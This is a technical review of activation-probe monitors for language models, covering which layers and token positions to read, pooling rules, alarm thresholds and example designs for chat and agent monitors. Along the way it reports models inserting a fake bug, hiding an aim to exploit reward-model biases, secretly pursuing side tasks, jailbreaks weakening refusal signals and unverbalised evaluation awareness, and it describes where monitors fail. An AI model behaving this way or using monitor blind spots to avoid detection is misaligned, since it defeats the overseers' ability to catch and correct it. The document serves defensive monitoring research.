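In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a patching map to choose a probe site, but did not choose the position where the answer starts. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one state at a time with the state from a run that named Toronto instead, which makes the statement true. Patches shifted the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. At the end of the prompt, where the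 answer starts, the states decoded directly into words like "TRUE". They therefore probed the full stop after the statement, at layer 15 of 40 (38% of the depth).

That site is also more practical. The end of the prompt holds a verdict because the prompt is written to elicit one, and ordinary text seldom is. Marks and Tegmark's probes used the statements without the labelled examples.

Chat models show a similar split between positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared states at the last token of the user's instruction with states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, the states for harmful requests the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, the states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless ones. The earlier position seems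 to encode whether a request is harmful, while the later one seems to encode whether the model will refuse it.

The model might have misjudged the requests it accepted, so the researchers added a causal test. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its states. The harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request.

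Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. A refusal probe at the answer-start position would correctly predict that the model will comply, but it would not detect that the request is harmful.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can fail at a causal site and succeed at a site with no causal effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both cases in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The model cuts an image into tiles, with one position per tile, and produces its answer from an extra position called CLS. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from these positions, and patched activations at the same kinds of position between images with different counts.

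| Position | Middle layers: probe accuracy | Middle layers: effect of a patch | Final layers: probe accuracy | Final layers: effect of a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile with a shape | Low | Changes the count | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Above 90% | None | Above 90% | Changes the count |

The most surprising result came from patching the state of a shape that appears in both images. When Huang and Chang copied the shape's middle-layer state from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one, the model answered "two". In an example with four shapes, the same kind of patch at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) raised the answer from one to two, but at layer 9 or later it had no effect. The state evidently held some information about the whole image, but not an exact count.

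Some of the results in the table follow from the architecture, since only CLS can affect the answer at the last layer. CLS may also seem to have no effect in the middle layers because higher layers still read the unpatched tiles and overwrite the patch. The dataset had only 1,000 images, a quarter of them held out for testing, so the low scores may understate what a better-trained probe could read. Even so, someone using a patching map to decide where to put a monitoring probe would have chosen the middle-layer tiles, where these probes did badly, over the final-layer tiles, where they did well.

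Whether unused information is good enough depends on what the monitor is for. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether four models that take speech as input could recognise a question by its intonation, or an emotion by the tone of voice, when the words gave no clue. At the answer-start position, the logit lens separated the categories well in late layers (AUROC of at least 0.81) for eight of eleven model-dataset pairs.

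The models' answers reflected much less of this information. Peng and Nuchged compared recall, the share of each category that a model identified, under three conditions:

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with written cue − transcript)

On intonation, three models recovered 30 to 36% of the possible gain. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered none. A linear probe could perfectly separate its states for questions and statements, yet the model labeled every clip a statement unless the text indicated otherwise. Seven of the eleven combinations showed this kind of underuse.

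The information could still affect the answer, because adding the average difference between two categories to the late state shifted the answer's log-odds in the expected direction in all 18 tests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a large enough addition raised the share of angry clips that the model recognised from 37% to 100%. But additions large enough for models to recognise every clip in one category also made them mislabel some clips from the opposite category, so the additions biased the answer without restoring the models' ability to distinguish the two.

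Peng and Nuchged also swapped whole states between clips, and all 16 average shifts were in the expected direction. For DeSTA's emotion clips, the chosen layer was the last of 32, where swapping in another clip's state has to reproduce that clip's output. A causal effect at a late site therefore doesn't mean the model makes full use of the property in an ordinary run.

### Layers for reading and layers for steering

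Steering experiments test one direction within a state, which is closer to what a linear probe reads. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) searched the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the best layer to detect three properties and the best block of five layers to steer them.

| Property | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
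|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situation | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

Some of this gap comes from the design. Bajwa and Poesio steered the tokens of a conversation, then measured the model's yes-or-no judgement of the conversation at a later position. Attention in higher layers had to carry the effect to that position, which favours early layers. Steering also changed these judgements much more than it changed what the model wrote, so which layers count as causal depends on the outcome measured.

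Their results are also evidence against the idea that a more causal direction makes a more robust detector. Logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high-stakes situations on unfamiliar data, but the difference between class averages gave the strongest steering.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. The best layers for steering were between 48 and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layers for probing ranged from 29 to 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best probe layer was the last of 28. Adding a direction for joy there affected the generated text no more than adding a random direction, but adding it at four lower layers had 26 times the effect.

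That comparison is between four layers and one. The effect at layer 18 alone was about seven times as large as at the last layer, but its confidence interval still included zero. The null result at the last layer is more informative because it means a site can have full causal weight while a readable direction within it has almost no effect.

A layer's probe accuracy has no consistent relationship to the benefit of steering at that layer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which compared speech models, found a correlation between the two of about zero for sex or gender in Whisper, but 0.64 for age in HuBERT.

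### A parallel from editing facts

Researchers had already tested a similar inference in fact editing, which changes some of a model's weights so that it states a different fact. Meng and colleagues had used their causal tracing map to choose which weights to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this choice on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there.

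At layer 6 of 28, the usual layer for editing, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing could do little to help here, because edits worked more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, where a change at the subject's last token can no longer reach the answer. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, measures of success and goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They concluded that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, not where best to change it.

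Later work supports their doubts about tracing but not about localization in general. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that choosing weights by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model. Edits were more robust when they targeted the layers that look up the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they used a probe to find these layers, looking for where its accuracy rose rapidly.

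Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behavior is located in a model. They used truthfulness probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and trained the best possible edit for them. This edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did, but so did edits to 16 random heads. They also tried editing single heads. Five of the 24 they chose at random worked equally well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

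They add that such localization can't be used to monitor behaviour, because changes in unrelated places can alter that behaviour. This claim is too strong for detection, since a probe needs a site that holds the information, not the only site that controls the behaviour. A trained edit can create effects that never occur in normal runs, so it is weaker evidence than swapping states between normal runs.

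Tracing has been more useful for choosing positions than for choosing layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same early and late sites as Meng and colleagues, in both diffusion and left-to-right models. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and much worse at the answer position. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

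### An oversight method built from a patching map

The best case for the inference comes from Variengien and Winsor, who used their map of retrieval tasks to defend against prompt injection, where text in the input diverts a model from its task. They asked Pythia models which city a story was set in and inserted a distractor that led the model to name another city. A person checked one trusted prompt with a different story and no distractor. The researchers then copied the model's state at the last position of that prompt into each untrusted run, at the middle layer where that state holds the question but not yet the answer.

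| Model | Distractor | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | Designed for the small model | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-12b | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12b | Designed for the large model | 15.5% | 97.5% |

The same patch can be used as a detector. If it changes the model's answer, the model was probably not answering the question. Variengien and Winsor also patched in the opposite direction and raised an alarm if either answer changed. This method caught 80% of the effective distractors in the small model, with false alarms on 16% of prompts without a distractor. In the large model, it caught 94%, with false alarms on 6%.

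The detector did much worse when the distractor happened to name the correct city. It flagged 6% of these cases in the small model, which was below its false alarm rate, and 36% in the large one. Copying in the trusted question can't change an answer that is already right, so only the reverse patch could help. It is also unclear whether the model was still following the distractor in these cases.

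The experiment covered one type of question and two models, and the trusted prompt had to contain the same question as the untrusted ones. Variengien and Winsor did not compare their method with a linear probe, which would need many labelled examples instead of one checked prompt. Their success supports using a patching map to find where a model represents its task, but not placing a probe wherever the causal weight is greatest, since a patch in the late layers would have copied the trusted story's city into every answer.

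### When a patching map should guide placement

A patching map is a good guide to where to put a probe when the two prompts differ in the property to be monitored and the score reflects that property. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse, so refusals alone could not have separated the two. The researchers needed a question that the model would answer differently depending on which direction they steered along.

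The effect should also appear where the architecture doesn't guarantee it. At the answer-start position, this means a layer where a patch transfers the property but not the source prompt's answer. The site also has to be easy to find in real use. The end of a user's message is easy to find, but the start of a reasoning model's answer may not be.

A probe must then work at that site on data unlike its training data. Testing probes at every layer takes less compute than intervening, so *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests using probes to narrow down the layers first. In one of its models, a probe could detect the information, but no corresponding intervention had a selective effect. Sometimes the exact layer hardly matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probe scores varied by at most 0.04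 AUROC beyond three eighths of the model's depth. A map of causal importance is then more useful for choosing a token position than a layer. Models can be trained in ways that defeat activation monitors, so developers should repeat these tests after further training.

A monitor that only has to detect something in the input can use a site with no causal effect if a probe works better there. But a monitor that has to predict the model's behaviour needs checking against what the model does. For DeSTA, a perfect probe for intonation would have mispredicted the model's answer to every spoken question.

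## Which layers and token positions work in tested monitors

Most successful monitors combine states from many token positions, and some combine several layers. They rarely read only the last layer or only the position where the answer starts.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) covers lies and sabotage by agents,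 and *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) covers wrong answers.

| Study | Model | Layers | Positions | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 (39%) | Whole conversation | Weighted average with learned weights |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One middle layer | Whole prompt | Highest average over 10 tokens, with learned weights |
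| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | All | Every token as the model writes | Moving average |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B and others | Six, from 30% to 90% | Last user and assistant turns, after an added question | Learned by a small transformer |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B | Best layer, often middle to late | Last token of the answer itself | None |

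The scores come from different tasks and test sets, so they can't be used to rank these monitors. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

### Choosing the layers

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 for their probes by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly, so the neighbouring layers would probably have worked about as well.

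Using more layers can help. Cunningham and colleagues joined the states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector. They tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. The extra layers add little computation. They estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

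The last layer alone is a weaker choice. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a model reads a finished response, and a probe on that model's states predicts whether the response contains a hallucination. With states averaged over the response, the final layer scored 0.67 to 0.74 across the four models tested, while the selected layer scored 0.73 to 0.80. The selected layer was about halfway up in Llama 3.1 8B. The lower final-layer scores fit the lens readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the last few layers mostly showed the next token.

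The choice of layer may still matter less than the system prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzes 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt's design, more than to the layer, the pooling rule or the training data.

### Turning many positions into one score

A linear probe gives the state h(t) at each token t a score, s(t) = w · h(t). A pooling rule then combines the scores of all T tokens:

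- **Last token:** s(T)
- **Mean:** (1/T) · Σ s(t)
- **Maximum:** the highest s(t)
- **Rolling mean:** the highest value of (1/k) · [s(i) + … + s(i+k−1)] over all starting points i, for a window of k tokens
- **Attention:** Σ a(t) · s(t), where the weights a(t) = softmax(q · h(t)) add up to 1 and the probe learns q as well as w

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 40 consecutive tokens in the middle are harmful. The harmful tokens score +3 and the others −2. The mean is −1.98, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, and the last token scores −2. The maximum and a 40-token rolling mean both reach +3. If the prompt is instead harmless but one stray token scores +5, the maximum is +5, a false alarm, while the rolling mean stays at or below about −1.8.

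The best rule for combining tokens depends on how much of the text reveals the property. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from rules that use every token, such as the mean and attention, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole context. On medical text, the maximum did nearly as well as the best rules, perhaps because a few specific words revealed the topic.

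Bajwa and Poesio credit the practice of averaging token scores to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who used linear probes in 2025 to detect strategic deception. Scoring every token also lets a reviewer see which words raised the score.

*Grounding Probes* found that, for detecting hallucinations, averaging over the response's tokens worked better than using any one token position it tested, in all 28 combinations of layer and model. The second-last token of the response scored 0.63 to 0.70. The last token of the prompt scored about 0.52, close to chance, because the model reading the text had not yet reached the response.

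A few lines can determine whether code is vulnerable. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), cross-validation selected either the maximum probe score or the highest average score over 16 tokens for each of five models. The probes classified 72 to 77% of held-out examples correctly, while the models were right only 49 to 52% of the time when asked for a yes or no answer.

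The last token can also give the best results. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of compliance detectors across 20 domains, reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The mean over the response alone reached 0.932, so most of the loss from averaging seems to have come from including the prompt. All the texts were shorter than about 500 tokens, so the last position had less to summarise.

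### New topics and very long prompts

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations with tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%.

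Single words caused some errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". It also gave a harmful request a lower score when the request came after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved performance significantly.

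Long prompts are a harder test. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests for cyberattacks hidden among whole code repositories. The ordinary long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
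| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest rolling mean with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention pooling fails for much the same reason as the mean. Even if each of 50 harmful tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, they get less than 1% of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has many more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. Averaging within a short window before taking the maximum was a good compromise. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

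The rolling-mean probe was less reliable on other kinds of new data. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

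### Scoring a response while the model writes it

Anthropic's monitor checks at every token whether to stop the response, but each of its training labels applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening even though only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 50%, because half the exchanges containing it are labelled harmful.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, giving z(t), and weight each position's training error by

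w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(t′)/τ)

The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positions that already look harmless count for little, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires the system to store only one number. Averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and together they worked best.

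In the full system, the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines both scores. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues list a refusal rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system in their comparison, so the improvement in refusals may be much smaller than it appears. The saving in computation is clearer, because the new system needs about an eighth as much as a two-stage version without the probe.

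The evidence that the probe also made the system more secure is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older version, which had no probe. At the older version's rate, they would have expected fewer than two in 198,000 attempts.

### The answer itself is a better place to look

Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong answers, comparing the end of the question with positions inside the response. One of these positions was the last token of the exact answer, which is "Hartford" in the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROCs for general knowledge (TriviaQA), a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns (WinoBias) and mathematics.

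| Model and position | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B, last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, end of question | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, last token of response | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, last token of exact answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

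The last token of the answer also worked better than both the first one and the token just before the answer (the answer-start position). A state at the end of the answer can combine the whole answer with the question, which should make a mismatch between them easier to detect.

A monitor must first find the exact answer within the response. Orgad and colleagues used another language model to extract it from the finished response, so their method is better suited to checking answers than to stopping them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on the same choice of token positions.

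A probe trained on factual questions could work on other factual questions, but on tasks requiring other skills, the probes did no better than simple measures based on the model's own probabilities. Even at a good position, a probe therefore still needs training data that resembles its intended use.

### Adding a question for the monitor to read

An agent that runs commands may never write an exact answer. One solution, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trace to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is to add a question to the transcript and read the model's states there. The version in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No", and applies a probe to the last token. Attention can bring information from the whole transcript to that position, so the probe can read a single token without depending on whichever word the agent wrote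 last.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself showed whether the model's last statement was false. After each step an agent took, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then used the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything in the context that raises both equally.

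The largest probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. It tests whether an agent is secretly working on a second task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

These are small leads, and some of the strongest commercial models could not be used as monitors because they blocked too many requests. The agents were also told to carry out the hidden task, which may make it easier to detect than unprompted sabotage. On BashArena's long runs, the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false positives.

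A test with two specially trained models is better evidence that probes can provide information beyond the text. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical. The probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

### Readings at the start of a response

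A lens can read the start of a response without labelled examples. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare four versions of a model:

- a baseline;
- a version trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks;
- the same model after reinforcement learning on coding, during which it learned to cheat;
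- that model after further safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour.

The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for code that the user needed, and half asked for code that would pass a test shown in the prompt. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten across the middle layers. They took readings at the colon after "Assistant" and at the word "I" when they forced the response to begin with it, and they also averaged readings over the first 20 tokens the model wrote by itself.

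The signal was strongest at the forced "I" and weaker in the 20-token average. At "I", the baseline showed almost none of these words, while the other three versions showed many. Their readings on a request for a function to check credit card numbers included "fake" and "fraud", although nothing in the request suggested cheating. On prompts unrelated to coding, no version showed the signal.

The words were already common in the version that had only read the documents, so they may partly reflect what the model had learned about cheating in general. Their presence doesn't show that the model planned to cheat on a particular prompt. The experiment supports using the lens to compare versions of a model, but it gives no false alarm rate for individual responses.

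A second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its training responses, and to hide this aim. At the start of its responses, the Jacobian lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the baseline. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not.

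During longer tasks, useful readings also appeared well after the start of the response. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one, the lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add". A monitor that read only the start would have missed both.

### Where the readings failed

Detecting that a model has recognised a test is harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that named either a real user or an AI evaluator, then used it to separate real conversations from test questions in six models, reading only the last token of each prompt. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

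In Nemotron-49B, however, the last token worked only in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and was close to chance in later ones. The state at such an early layer holds little beyond the token itself and its immediate context, so the score may reflect how the two kinds of prompt end. Averaging over all tokens recovered the distinction in the middle layers. Across the six models, the last-token scores barely correlated with whether a model wrote that it was being tested.

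Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They tried to predict whether the symbol would appear from 11 points in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, all before the symbol itself. Ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian-lens readouts and a model trained to answer questions about activations all failed to predict it reliably.

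The difficulty may come partly from what the symbol represents. When a system prompt identified the model as part of the family that uses the symbol, § appeared in 99.7% of its answers to the exam questions in MMLU but in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a safety test. The symbol therefore mostly marked questions that looked like an exam. But some of the probes were trained on reasoning about such questions, and they failed too. The researchers had built every method on the original model, so further training may also have changed the states the methods relied on.

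Probes are also weak at predicting early how a model's reasoning will turn out. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model would finish an olympiad-style problem within 10,000 tokens. After 50 tokens, a probe had an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for text features such as repetition. At token 150, probes worked best at layer 20 of 28 and were close to chance at the final layers.

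With only 200 generations, the overall advantage over the text features was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. This raises the average AUC for pure noise above 0.5, so some of the 0.615 may be an artefact.

### From a good score to a useful alarm

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, but an operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 92% score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases misses every harmful one.

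Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent exposed to malicious instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. For other probes, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7 to 20.0% false alarms on the test data.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme example. Its probe on GLM-4.7-Flash detected falsified claims in a Gemini agent's transcripts with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with such claims at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

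Repeated readings make false alarms more likely. If each independent reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten readings is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The threshold should therefore limit false alarms per conversation or run.

Setting it also requires enough harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most α, a developer needs at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

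independent examples, which is 59 for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. With the minimum number, the threshold has to sit at the highest harmless score, which may be too high to catch much. With 3,000 examples and a 1% limit, it can drop to about the 20th-highest score.

### A monitor for a chat model

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in a chat model with 80 layers. Layers 24, 34, 43, 53, 62 and 72 are spaced about evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The developer can train a probe on each of these layers and another on all six together, then keep the simplest one that performs well on validation data.

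The probe should score every token of the prompt, and every token of the response as the model writes it. A reasonable starting rule is to take the highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens, which can catch a short harmful passage without reacting to a single word. The developer should compare this rule with attention pooling and with single readings at the end of the user's message and at the answer-start position. If a single reading performs as well on new data, the probe doesn't need the other positions.

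For the final test, the developer should hold out entire sources of data, because random rows from the same source are too similar to the training set. The test should include attacks spread over several turns, rewritten attacks, prompts as long as the model accepts, and legitimate security questions. The developer should set the threshold using the highest score from each of a separate set of ordinary conversations.

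Now suppose the model handles a million conversations a day and one in 1,000 contains a real attack. If the probe performs as McKenzie and colleagues' best one did, catching 43% at a 1% false alarm rate, the daily result is:

| | Attacks | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 430 | 9,990 |
| Still flagged after a second classifier | 387 | about 100 |

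The last row assumes that the second classifier confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and clears 99% of the false alarms. Without it, only 4% of the flagged conversations would be attacks, far too few to justify refusing every flagged conversation. The probe would still miss 570 attacks a day. Loosening its threshold to pass on closer to 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe does, should catch more of them, but the second classifier would then have to check about 50,000 harmless conversations a day.

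A deployed system may still need adjustment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology questions handed to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests.

### A monitor for a long-running agent

For an agent that takes 100 steps per run, the same six depths are a sensible starting point, but the token positions should change. After each tool call, the developer can copy the transcript into a separate branch, add a question about unrequested actions there so that the agent never sees it, and take the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". A rolling mean over the tokens of each step gives a second score, which may catch a brief signal when the agent changes course.

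A run's score is the highest score of any step. To test the monitor, the developer should hold out whole environments and types of sabotage, and include honest runs that involve suspicious-looking work, such as changing passwords at the user's request. A text monitor should read the same steps for comparison. The test should also record whether the alarm comes before the harmful action takes effect, since a correct alarm 20 steps later may be useless.

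Suppose one run in 1,000 involves sabotage, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of complete honest runs raise an alarm. In 10,000 runs, there will be about 100 false alarms. If the monitor catches half of the ten sabotaged runs, reviewers will find five real cases among about 105 alarms. If the developer instead allowed a 1% false alarm rate at each step, and each run had 100 independent steps, about 63% of honest runs would raise an alarm, or roughly 6,300 runs.
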